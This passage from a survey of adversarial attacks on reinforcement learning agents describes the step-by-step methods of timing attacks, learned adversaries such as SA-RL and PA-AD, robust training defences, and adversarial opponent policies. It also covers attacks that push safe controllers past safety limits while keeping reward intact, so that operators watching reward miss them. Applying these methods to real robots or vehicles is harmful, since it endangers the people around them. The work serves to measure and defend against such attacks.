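Qu and colleagues tested policies trained with four algorithms on six games and found that the same threshold could select very different numbers of frames. In Pong and Seaquest, DQN policies kept much of their score until the threshold was close to 1, while PPO policies were more sensitive to it. They attribute the difference to the softmax that converts DQN's estimates into probabilities. When the estimates are close together, the probabilities are nearly equal, so few frames fall below a low threshold. The right threshold therefore depends on how the victim was trained as well as on the game.

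### Steering the victim to a chosen screen

Lin and colleagues also designed an "enchanting attack", which tries to bring the victim to a particular state after H steps. It requires a model trained on video to predict how the game's screen changes after each action. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences of H actions, predicts the final screen for each and keeps the 400 whose screens are closest to the target. The attacker then samples new sequences that resemble those 400 and repeats the process.

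The attacker adds noise to make the victim take the plan's first action. It then plans again from the actual next screen, so one failed step or bad prediction doesn't ruin the attempt.

The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games when the target was less than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random. The prediction model can't predict where the next enemy will be, so the attacker plans for states that don't occur. Any attack that relies on predicted states has this weakness.

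These success rates measure how often the attack led the agent to a target screen, not how much harm it did. Lin and colleagues avoided choosing targets by hand by taking random actions from a saved point in the game and using the resulting screen as the target. A real attacker would want a harmful target, such as a car hitting an obstacle, and someone would have to specify it. Lin and colleagues also measured success by the overall difference between the target screen and the one the agent reached, which may barely change when a small object such as a ball is in the wrong place.

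### Scoring the damage before it happens

Sun and colleagues argue that the preference gap considers only the current step and ignores what follows. Their critical point attack predicts the consequences of each possible strike before choosing one. A person first writes a function T that gives a danger score to any state. At each step, the attacker then does the following:

1. It predicts the state M steps ahead if the victim plays normally. Call this state s.
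2. It lists every sequence of actions that it could induce over the next N steps, where N is no larger than M.
3. For each sequence, it predicts the state s′ that the victim would reach after M steps, with the victim choosing its own actions once the attack is over.
4. It calculates the damage, |T(s′) − T(s)|. If the damage exceeds a threshold Δ, it carries out that sequence, and otherwise it waits one step and starts again.

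Sun and colleagues tried this in TORCS, a car racing simulator, with N = 1 and M = 3. They defined T as the car's distance from the center of the road. Suppose that in three steps the car would be 0.1 from the center without an attack, and 1.0 from it with an attack that turned the wheel sharply. The damage is 0.9, which exceeds the threshold Δ = 0.82 that worked best in their tests, so the attacker attacks. The attacker checks 200 steering angles at every step. If it planned two steps at a time, it would have to check 40,000 combinations.

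Because the formula uses an absolute value, a strike that moved the car from 1.0 back to 0.1 would get the same damage score. This rarely matters if the victim drives well, because the car is already near the center. The method therefore relies on a competent victim as well as a good choice of T.

The Atari games Pong and Breakout needed a different T, which for both was the distance between the paddle and the ball multiplied by the probability that the ball was heading for the victim's side (the right edge of the screen in Pong and the bottom in Breakout). One-step attacks weren't enough to make the paddle miss, so Sun and colleagues set N and M to 2.

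The threshold Δ also had to change. The attack worked well with Δ between 9 and 56 in Pong and between 23 and 43 in Breakout, so a value such as 30 would have worked in both games. That value would be useless in TORCS, where T uses a different scale.

The attacker also had unusual access to the games. Its prediction model used the console's memory instead of pixels, because a predicted screen doesn't directly give the position of the ball. The model's data came from the victim's own training process, with about 20 million frames for training and 5 million for testing. The attacker needed the victim's policy both to predict its normal actions and to compute noise that would produce a chosen action. In TORCS, the model used the car's sensor readings, and the attack correctly identified critical moments 81.5% of the time.

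### Why predicted reward did not replace the danger score

Sun and colleagues could have avoided writing a new T for each task by using predicted reward instead, but their predictions became less accurate the further ahead they looked. They do not report how much accuracy fell.

Looking only a short way ahead wouldn't help either. In Pong, for example, most steps carry no reward, so two plans can have the same predicted reward even if one leaves the paddle in a hopeless position. The distance between paddle and ball reveals the difference earlier, but someone who uses it is in effect forecasting the reward from their own knowledge of the game.

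In TORCS, the reward increases with the car's speed along the road and decreases with its distance from the center. Sun and colleagues used the distance term as T, so their damage measure came partly from whoever designed the victim's reward.

The victim's estimate of its future return might have been a better general measure, because it covers more than the next few steps. Kos and Song had already used such an estimate for timing, though only for the current screen. Schott and colleagues describe attacks that compute noise using the network that produces this estimate, so the attacker doesn't have to train a separate adversary. Using the estimate as T in Pong would have required predicted screens, since the victim's network can't read console memory. Any errors in the estimate would also have affected the timing of the attack.

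### One attacked step against eighty

Sun and colleagues compared their attack with the preference gap on the same tasks. The table shows how many steps each method had to attack to cause a large loss of reward. It also includes their second method, the antagonist attack, which learns when to attack. A dash means they reported no result.

| Task | Preference gap | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
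|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | – |
| InvertedPendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |

The difference was largest in TORCS, where attacks timed by the preference gap needed about 20% of the steps in a 400-step episode. The gap tended to be high between steps 65 and 95, when the car was on a straight road and had time to recover from a mistake. Sun and colleagues attribute the strong preference there to the larger rewards available on the straight. The critical point attack usually fell between steps 105 and 135, near a corner, where the car was less stable.

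The victim's training method may also have contributed. The victim with seven fixed steering settings was trained with A3C, which raises the probability of actions that do better than expected. With enough training, such a policy can become almost certain of an action that is only slightly better than the others, in which case its confidence is a poor measure of how much reward a mistake would lose.

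A DQN's estimates are more informative, because the difference between the highest and lowest is the estimated loss in return from taking the worst action once and then playing normally. The victims in Pong and Breakout were also A3C policies, so the comparison did not include the preference gap on a DQN, where it might have done better.

The Atari step counts also seem to cover a single rally or life, not a full game. Six steps made up 9.0% of the steps in Pong, and five made up 4.5% in Breakout, which implies stretches of about 67 and 111 steps. A full game of Pong is much longer. Kos and Song attacked every tenth frame about 125 times, which implies roughly 1,250 frames. At two steps per point, an attacker would need to attack 42 steps to make the victim lose all 21 points.

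On that reading, the advantage of hand-made knowledge in Breakout looks smaller. A game has five lives, so attacking two steps per life would take ten steps. Qu and colleagues ruined a DQN policy's score with about six, using an entropy-based timing rule that requires no knowledge of Breakout. This suggests that a general rule can sometimes be just as sparse, but it doesn't show that entropy is the better rule, because the victims and the kinds of noise were different.

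The comparison also doesn't isolate timing, because the two attacks choose actions differently. The critical point attack searches for an action that leads to a dangerous state, while the preference gap attack always pushes the victim towards its least preferred action. A fairer test would choose actions the same way in both attacks and vary only the timing rule.

### Learning when to strike

The antagonist attack replaces T with a second policy. At each step, this antagonist takes the current state as input and outputs a number p and an action a′. If p is above 0.5, the attacker adds noise that makes the victim take a′. Otherwise the victim acts normally. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, and it can attack only up to a fixed number of times per episode. The adversaries of Zhang and colleagues learn from the same reversed reward but alter every observation.

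In Pong and Breakout, the antagonist needed one more step than the critical point attack and two or three fewer than the preference gap. Sun and colleagues attribute the extra step to having to find a strategy without domain knowledge. It is a small drawback, since the antagonist needs no hand-made danger score, prediction model or access to the console's memory. However, Sun and colleagues measured the difference in only these two games and reported no antagonist result for TORCS, where the choice of T seemed to help most.

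The antagonist also works with continuous actions, which the preference gap can't handle. Sun and colleagues' abstract reports "fewer than 5 steps" for the four MuJoCo tasks, though HalfCheetah took exactly five. The tasks' rules may explain some of the variation. In the standard versions, an episode of Hopper, Walker2d or InvertedPendulum ends when the body falls or tips too far, so one bad movement can eliminate all later reward. HalfCheetah continues until the time limit, which gives the victim a chance to recover.

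The antagonist still depends on the environment. During training, it must receive the victim's reward and be able to make the victim fail repeatedly. Sun and colleagues trained their MuJoCo antagonists for 8 million frames. At about 4 milliseconds per step, that is almost nine hours of continuous movement, which is easy in a simulator but could wreck a physical robot. They also trained a separate antagonist for each cap on strikes, from one to five. They produced the noise with Carlini and Wagner's method, which requires access to the victim's network.

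Schott and colleagues compare how much computation the attacks require. A timing rule such as the preference gap requires one pass through a network at every step, plus the computation of noise at the steps it selects. A trained attacker requires a similar amount during the attack, but training it beforehand takes additional computation.

### Sparse attacks are hard to learn

When strikes are capped, the attacker's outputs have no effect after its last strike, but the episode continues and adds irrelevant steps to the training data. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, therefore end each training episode when the strikes run out. The attacker's inputs also include the number of strikes left and the action the victim is about to take.

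Fan and colleagues tested their method on a left turn across traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator. In most cases, the attacker caused collisions more than 90% of the time within three strikes. By their measure of damage per strike, it was at least 130% more efficient than an attacker with no limit. They criticize earlier timing rules for their hand-tuned thresholds and say that their own method needs no domain knowledge. However, while it removes the hand-made timing rule, it still relies on a hand-made definition of harm, in the form of a reward for causing safety violations. They designed this reward because lowering the victim's reward might lead only to sudden braking or a slower journey.

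*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) handles the irrelevant steps by giving the attacker separate outputs for when to attack and which action to induce. Training updates the choice of action only on steps with an attack, because that choice has no effect on other steps.

*Sharpening the Spear* (2025) reports that an attacker with few strikes explores too little, which makes training unstable. It proposes starting by training the attacker to imitate recordings of successful attacks. This helps even when the recorded attacks are not the best possible, but someone has to produce successful attacks in that environment first. ARCS, an attack whose settings come from an automated search, also concentrates on critical states.

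Training an attacker to choose its moments is not always worthwhile. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies a related attack in which a jammer blocks new commands and the machine keeps following the last one it received. The paper compares a trained jammer with a greedy rule that jams whenever the next step would take the machine further from balance. The rule measures distance from balance with a formula that plays the same role as T. A standard calculation derives this formula from the machine's equations of motion, so nobody has to invent a new one for each machine.

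On a pendulum, the trained jammer needed about as much jamming time as the greedy rule but was more reliable against one of the four controllers. On a simulated drone with a classical controller, the trained jammer caused a crash every time, with an average of 0.76 seconds of jamming. The greedy rule succeeded in 58% of episodes and needed 2.07 seconds when it did. The drone can fail by tilting too far or by drifting too far in either of two directions, and Haroon and colleagues think this gives a planned attack more to exploit.

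Against two other drone controllers, however, jamming at regular intervals took only about half as long as the trained jammer. Training was also laborious. Haroon and colleagues trained 84 jammers for each machine, covering seven settings, four controllers and three random seeds, and had to adjust the reward for a crash by hand.

### Moving a trained attacker to another game

These results concern method transfer, since each attacker was tested in the environment where it was trained. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) also tested trained attackers on games they had not been trained on. Each attacker was a DQN that used the screen image to decide only whether to attack, while PGD computed the noise.

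The attacker's reward had two equally weighted parts. One was the share of strikes that changed the victim's action minus the share of steps attacked. The other was the victim's loss of score, scaled in a way that required the game's highest and lowest possible scores. Li and colleagues also used this measure to evaluate the attacks, and that choice favors their own attacker over rules designed for another purpose.

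The table gives results for PGD noise, and higher numbers mean better attacks. "Even timing" means the strikes were spread evenly over the game, with no attempt to find critical moments.

| Game attacked | Attacker trained on this game | Attackers trained on other games | Preference gap | Even timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.98 | 0.04 to 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Seaquest | 0.81 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
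| Boxing | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.82 | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Li and colleagues interpret scores of around 0.5 as evidence of some ability to transfer, but an attacker can score 0.5 without choosing when to attack. If it attacks at every step, always changes the victim's action and reduces the victim's score to the minimum, the first part of the measure is 0 and the second is 1, which average to 0.5.

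All 20 transferred attackers did worse than attacks spaced evenly over the same game. An attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.04 in Pong, where evenly spaced attacks scored 0.81. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs further training when it is moved to a new game. The preference gap, which needs only a new threshold for each game, beat every transferred attacker in all five games.

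## Training an adversary to find the worst observation noise

In most of the attacks described so far, a standard method such as FGSM or PGD computed the noise, and the attacker at most learned when to attack. An attacker can instead learn what to show the victim at every step to lower its return over the whole episode. This attacker needs no timing rule or hand-made danger score. Researchers can also use it to estimate the most damage that any noise within a given budget could do to a policy.

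### The worst case as a decision problem

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to an ordinary Markov decision process, the set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the victim when the true state is s. The adversary picks some ŝ from B(s), the victim chooses its action from π(a | ŝ), and the environment transitions from the true state s.

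For example, if a car steers by GPS, B(s) could contain every position within the sensor's error of the true position, and a policy that trusts the reading may drive into a wall. Zhang and colleagues describe B(s) as task-specific, so someone has to choose it for each environment.

If the victim is fixed, the lowest expected return that an adversary can force from state s satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

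where p gives the transition probabilities. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V leads to the correct values, as Zhang and colleagues proved. In a small environment with known transitions, a computer can therefore find the worst case exactly.

Suppose an episode starts in state A, where the victim can leave and collect 8 or continue to state B. In B, the right action earns 10 and the wrong one leads to a trap worth 0. Without an attack, the victim continues to B and earns 10. The attacker can make the victim take either action in either state. With γ = 1, the lowest value of B is min(10, 0) = 0, so the lowest value of A is min(8, 0) = 0.

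The worst adversary does nothing in A and attacks in B, so the victim loses 10 in reward. If an adversary instead blocks the victim's best action in A, the victim goes to the exit and still collects 8, losing only 2.

### Merging the victim with the environment

The transitions are usually unknown, so the attacker has to learn from experience. Zhang and colleagues showed how in their 2021 paper, using a lemma from the earlier work. As long as the victim is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. The adversary's action is the observation ŝ that it shows, and the merged process has these transitions and rewards:

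p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) r(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s. Any ŝ outside B(s) brings a large penalty, so the optimal policy never chooses one. The optimal policy of this merged process is the admissible adversary that most reduces that victim's reward. Because the process is an ordinary Markov decision process, any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for that policy.

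Zhang and colleagues first tried this in a gridworld, where an agent earns +1 for reaching a target and −1 for entering a trap. The agent stored a value for every cell instead of using a neural network, and it had learned the best route exactly. The adversary could only report a cell next to the true one, yet it repeatedly led the agent into a trap, so the agent's total reward fell without limit.

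The experiment separates two weaknesses that attacks on Atari policies mix together. The first is that a network may misread a slightly altered screen. The second is that the right move in one cell can be disastrous in a neighboring cell, which is why the gridworld agent failed even though it read its observations perfectly. Making a network less sensitive to noise addresses only the first weakness.

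Memory helped the agent against a fixed adversary. An agent in this setting has incomplete information about its position, but its past observations and actions help it work out where it really is. A standard solver for problems with incomplete information found a policy with eight internal memory states that earned close to the full reward.

### Learned noise on the MuJoCo robots

For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as the adversary. The network receives the true state and outputs a change to it, which is clipped to the budget before the victim receives the altered state. PPO trains the network, using the negative of the victim's reward. Later papers call this black-box attack SA-RL.

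The table compares the trained adversary with random noise and with Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack on these victims. Robust Sarsa trains a network to estimate the return of each action, then uses the network's gradient to push the victim towards actions with low estimated returns. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

| Task | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
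|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |

Robust Sarsa made the Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop moving, which left them with a small positive return. SA-RL made them move backwards, which gave them a negative return because these tasks mainly reward forward speed. Getting a negative return requires a long series of coordinated wrong actions. SA-RL's advantage over Robust Sarsa was smaller in Hopper and Walker2d, probably because a fall ends the episode in those tasks.

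The search also covered 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries per victim but only 30 versions of Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa still did more damage to 5 of the 28 victims in the paper's full results, and 4 of those 5 had trained against an adversary. The lemma guarantees that the solution of the merged process is the worst adversary, but PPO doesn't always find it.

### Choosing the action first and the pixels second

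The SA-RL adversary is harder to train when the victim's observations are images. For a Pong policy, it would have to output 28,224 numbers at every step and learn from the reward alone which of them matter. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* with an attack called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). The critical point attack came from a different team.

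PA-AD divides the work between a director, which learns, and an actor, which only computes. Against a policy that always takes its preferred action, each step goes as follows:

1. The director looks at the true state and names an action for the victim to take.
2. The actor uses the victim's gradient to find a change within the budget that makes this action more likely. In most of the Atari experiments this was a single FGSM step.
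3. The victim acts on the altered observation.
4. The director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed and updates its policy.

In Pong, the director chooses among six joystick actions instead of 28,224 pixel changes. For robots with continuous actions, it chooses target forces, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to them as it can. The antagonist attack also learned which action to induce, but it could attack only a few times per episode.

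If the victim chooses its actions at random from a set of probabilities, the director only needs to output a direction in which to shift those probabilities. Sun and colleagues proved that the policies the attacker can turn the victim into within the budget always include a worst case on the outermost boundary of the set, so the actor can shift the probabilities as far in that direction as the budget allows.

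The theorem holds because the return changes monotonically as the action probabilities in one state move along a straight line. If a small change in some direction lowers the return, a larger change in the same direction lowers it further. In practice, the actor solves this version of the problem only approximately, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

The table shows the results of attacks on DQN policies for seven Atari games, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The column for step-by-step attacks gives the best result from four methods that choose the noise for each screen without planning ahead.

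| Game | Budget ε | No attack | Best step-by-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

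SA-RL and PA-AD each trained for 5 million frames, but SA-RL did about as much harm as random noise, while PA-AD reduced the score to its lowest possible value in three of the games. All these budgets are smaller than one 8-bit brightness step, so the attacker must alter the pixel values after the program has scaled them.

Sun and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker can force a chosen output. At ε = 0.005, a 100-step attack made a Pong policy take a randomly chosen target action every time. The same attack made an image classifier with a similar network give a chosen label only 15% of the time. They attribute the difference partly to training. A classifier learns to separate the correct label clearly from the others, while a DQN learns accurate action values, which can be close together.

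On MuJoCo, the ranking of the two learned attacks depends on the victim. The first pair of result columns below comes from Sun and colleagues, who attacked the same victims as Zhang and colleagues. The second pair comes from Li and colleagues, who trained new victims with PPO for their 2025 comparison of ordinary and robust training.

| Task | SA-RL, original victims | PA-AD, original victims | SA-RL, new victims | PA-AD, new victims |
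|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 160 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 804 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −356 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | −872 | −2,580 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

PA-AD was clearly stronger on Ant both times, which fits the argument about size, since an Ant observation contains 111 numbers and the policy controls only eight forces. On Hopper the order reversed. SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah both times, even though it has no access to the victim's network. Both methods therefore work on victims they weren't designed for, but testing with only one can miss the worst case.

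### Where the step-by-step attacks fall short

Sun and colleagues sorted the earlier attacks into four classes:

- MinBest lowers the probability of the victim's best action, as Huang and colleagues did with FGSM.
- MaxWorst raises the probability of the action with the lowest estimated return.
- MinQ lowers the average estimated return of the victim's actions. Robust Sarsa belongs to this class.
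- MaxDiff changes the victim's action probabilities as much as possible.

All four choose to exit in the example with states A and B, because exiting is not the victim's best action in A, has a lower estimated return than continuing (8 against 10), and differs from what the victim would normally do. But the estimate of 10 assumes that the victim will play normally in B, where the attacker can interfere.

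If the victim sometimes left at A by chance, the worst adversary would make it more likely to continue, which is the opposite of what MinBest does.

An attacker could correct the estimates by assuming the worst possible play from B onwards, which solves this example but not every case. When the budget allows only a partial shift in probabilities, the damage also depends on which of the better actions become less likely, and MaxWorst ignores this.

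For each class, Sun and colleagues constructed an environment in which the attack can miss the worst case. The MinBest result is the strongest, because none of the attack's solutions in that environment is a worst case. For the other three classes, they state only that at least one solution is not a worst case.

These constructions don't show how often the problem arises or how much it matters, but the Atari results give some idea. In RoadRunner, planning ahead lowered the score from 5,765 to 0, while in Seaquest it made almost no difference.

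### What a learned adversary still needs

PA-AD ran on both Atari and MuJoCo with only its actor adapted, which is good evidence that the method transfers. Neither the PA-AD paper nor the SA-RL paper tested whether the perturbations transfer. Sun and colleagues suggest computing the noise on a substitute policy when the attacker can't see the victim's network, but left this for later work.

The training also takes a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD adversaries for each MuJoCo victim and reported the strongest. If each adversary trained for 2 million steps, as in their timed runs on the three smaller tasks, the total was 100 million steps per victim, compared with about 2 million to train the victim.

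A narrow search over attack settings can make a policy look safer than it is. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings on Walker2d, where the victim normally scored about 4,500. With SA-RL, only one combination reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the runs reduced it below 2,000.

The reversed reward can also be too sparse to learn from. In MountainCar, where the lowest possible return is −200, PA-AD lowered the victim's return to −199, while SA-RL lowered it only to −128 after the same number of steps.

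A person still sets the budget for each task. It ranged from 0.0002 to 0.005 across the Atari games and victims, which makes it hard to compare damage between tasks. The same budget can also cause very different amounts of damage depending on where the attacker uses it.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the inputs of a simulated four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. When they spread the noise evenly over the inputs, the robot strayed slightly but still reached the goal. When they concentrated the same noise budget on the inputs from the front, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal. Choosing the front inputs required knowledge of the task. Their attack, STAR, uses a mask to reduce noise on inputs that matter little, but it requires full access to the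 victim's network.

### Training victims against learned adversaries

Defenders have tried to address both the network's errors and the policy's own weakness. For the network's errors, the 2020 paper showed that the victim's loss of return is at most a constant α times the largest change that the noise can cause in its action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained policies to give similar outputs for similar observations, using methods such as SA-PPO.

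The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward, but two returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore useful only when the noise shifts the probabilities by less than about one percentage point.

SA-PPO worked better than the bound would suggest, but it sometimes had a much lower return than the ordinary policy when there was no attack. On HalfCheetah, it raised the return under the strongest attack in the 2021 tests from −660 to 3,028, but its return without an attack was 3,632, about half that of the ordinary policy. Its return without an attack was about a quarter lower than the ordinary policy's on Ant, and no lower on Hopper and Walker2d.

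To address the second weakness, Zhang and colleagues introduced ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). It trains the adversary against a fixed victim, then the victim against the fixed adversary, and repeats. The best version added a memory network and the smoothness penalty. On HalfCheetah, it scored 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the strongest attack.

That protection did not fully carry over to a different adversary. On Ant, the best ATLA policy earned 3,765 under SA-RL, the attack it had trained against, but PA-AD cut this to 220 with the same budget. Sun and colleagues then trained victims against PA-AD instead, and on Ant their policy earned 2,986 under the strongest attack they tried.

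PA-AD had mixed results against robust Atari policies. At ε = 1/255, it did not lower the score of a BankHeist policy trained with a smoothness penalty. At ε = 3/255, it cut a robust RoadRunner policy's score from about 39,000 to 1,366, while the best step-by-step attack cut it to 9,808.

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that there may be no single policy that is best in every state once the adversary responds to it. Later theory, which Li and colleagues build on, assumes that the noise never changes which action is best. Under that assumption, the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one, so robustness need not reduce performance. This assumption fails in the gridworld, because neighbouring cells call for different moves.

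Li and colleagues attribute the loss of ordinary return on the MuJoCo tasks to training. A very strong adversary creates many points where small changes to the policy no longer help, so training stops at a cautious, low-scoring policy. In a two-state toy problem, training got stuck at such a point from about a third of the starting policies.

Their remedy, BARPO, trains the victim against a weaker adversary, the MaxDiff attack, which only tries to change the victim's action probabilities as much as possible. This heuristic can miss the worst case. BARPO also mixes in ordinary training, but training against the weaker adversary alone raised the ordinary return by 75% to 156% compared with training against the strongest one.

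In the table, the first figure in each pair is the return without an attack, and the second is the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Task | Ordinary training | Training against the strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
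| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how common attacks must be before robust training improves average return. Training against the strongest adversary does so on Ant only if attackers strike in more than about 44% of episodes, and on HalfCheetah in more than 74%. For BARPO the threshold is about 6% on both. Where one failure could injure someone, average return is the wrong measure, and robust training would be justified at a much lower rate of attack.

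Much of the conflict between performance and robustness therefore comes from the training method. BARPO's policies still lose 34% to 64% of their return under the worst attack.

### Attacks that break safety limits

An attacker who reverses the reward aims to make the victim do its task badly, but that may not be the harm that matters. A delivery robot could arrive on time but break the speed limit all the way. Safe reinforcement learning assigns each step a safety cost and a reward, and trains the policy to earn reward while keeping the total cost below a threshold. If an attacker raises the cost and leaves the reward intact, an operator who monitors only the reward won't notice the attack.

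Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams of such controllers by altering what a few members observe. For those members, their method first chooses actions that would raise the team's safety cost even if the others responded as helpfully as possible. It then searches for noise that makes the members take those actions, much as PA-AD's actor does. They report that this raised safety costs more than earlier attacks did, with little loss of reward. The attacker needs the victims' policies and an estimate of future safety costs.

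Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, removed both requirements. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of a controller doing its task safely, and a matching environment in which to practise. It has no description of what counts as unsafe. From this material it builds three models:

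1. A dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action.
2. A stand-in policy π̂ learns the task in the practice environment.
3. A constraint score ĉ learns to give −1 to observations from the recordings and +1 to observations from the stand-in's own attempts.

The stand-in also learns to avoid observations with high scores, and the attacker alternates between updating the stand-in and updating the score. The method assumes that a safe controller avoids certain states because they are dangerous, so states that appear only in the stand-in's attempts may be dangerous. During the attack, PGD searches for the noise δ that maximizes ĉ(f(o, π̂(o + δ))), where o is the true observation. The attacker then shows o + δ to the real controller.

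Fan and colleagues tested the attack on two simulated cars, two simulated drones and the MetaDrive driving simulator. In one car task, the average number of unsafe steps in a 300-step episode rose from 0.1 to 257 at the largest budget. In MetaDrive, the number of steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.9 per episode, while the task reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of those, it also beat attacks that could use the victim's own estimates of reward and safety cost.

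They also drove a small robot car around an indoor track and altered the encoded camera image and motion readings that its controller received. The car left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 with random noise.

Recordings of a different policy for the same task worked about as well on average as the victim's own, and in one car task they worked where the victim's had failed. Keeping a controller's data secret would therefore give little protection if someone else has published recordings of the same task.

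The method replaces a hand-written definition of danger with recordings, but it still depends on the environment. The attacker practises in a copy of each task and trains new models for it, and Fan and colleagues did not test transfer to other tasks or dynamics. They set the noise budgets separately for each task, from 0.003 to 0.007 in MetaDrive and up to 0.20 in three of the others. For one drone they stopped at 0.05 because stronger noise ended episodes early, which lowered the total cost even though the drone broke the rules more often per step.

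Smoothness penalties were the most reliable defence. In one car task, the best of them cut the attack's safety cost from 96.8 to 0.8. But they also reduced reward when there was no attack, from 1,137 to 553 in one drone task. Training against other attacks helped against random noise but much less against this attack, and in that drone task it raised the safety cost from 66 to between 108 and 210. Adding noise to the recordings before release did not reliably help, and in the same task it sometimes made the attack several times more damaging.

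## Opponents that beat simulated wrestlers with strange movements

The researcher Adam Gleave pointed out in an interview with Filan (2020) that an attacker who can rewrite a robot's sensor readings has easier ways to break the robot. A hostile driver can't add noise to another car's camera image, but can change what the camera captures by driving oddly in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies*, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), the attacker is the victim's opponent in a two-player game and can affect what the victim observes only through its own actions.

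### Freezing the victim

The game's transition function is T(s, a_α, a_ν), where a_α is the adversary's move and a_ν is the victim's, and R_α is the adversary's reward. Gleave and colleagues freeze the victim's policy π_ν and merge it with the environment, as Zhang and colleagues later did for SA-RL:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν) and R′_α(s, a_α) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν ~ π_ν(· | s)

The attacker makes legal moves in the game instead of feeding the victim false observations. Even an attacker who knows the game's physics exactly can't calculate what state a move will lead to, because that also depends on the victim's policy network, which the attacker can't inspect. The attacker has to learn by playing against the victim, and may do so as often as it likes.

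Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the victim. Gleave said that if he had amnesia and had to play chess against the same person repeatedly, that person would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid.

### The games and the training budget

A team at OpenAI trained the victim policies and published their weights. The policies learned by self-play, each training against older versions of its opponent for 680 to 1,360 million steps. All the games run in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

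| Game | Victim's task | How the adversary wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Kick a ball between the goalposts | The victim fails to score and the adversary stays near the goal | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Run across a finish line | The victim fails to reach the line | 1 |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing longer than the opponent | The victim falls first | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | The victim falls first | 4 |

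The adversary started as a random network and trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the steps used to train the victim. It received one reward at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries and reported the best.

Gleave had not expected this to work, because a random network almost never beats a capable victim and coming close earned no reward. He credits his collaborator Michael Dennis with persisting.

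In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the opponent trained through self-play. It fell to the ground and stayed there, twisting its limbs into odd positions, and the runner fell over although the adversary never touched it. The adversarial goalie in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground and beat its victims more often than ordinary opponents did.

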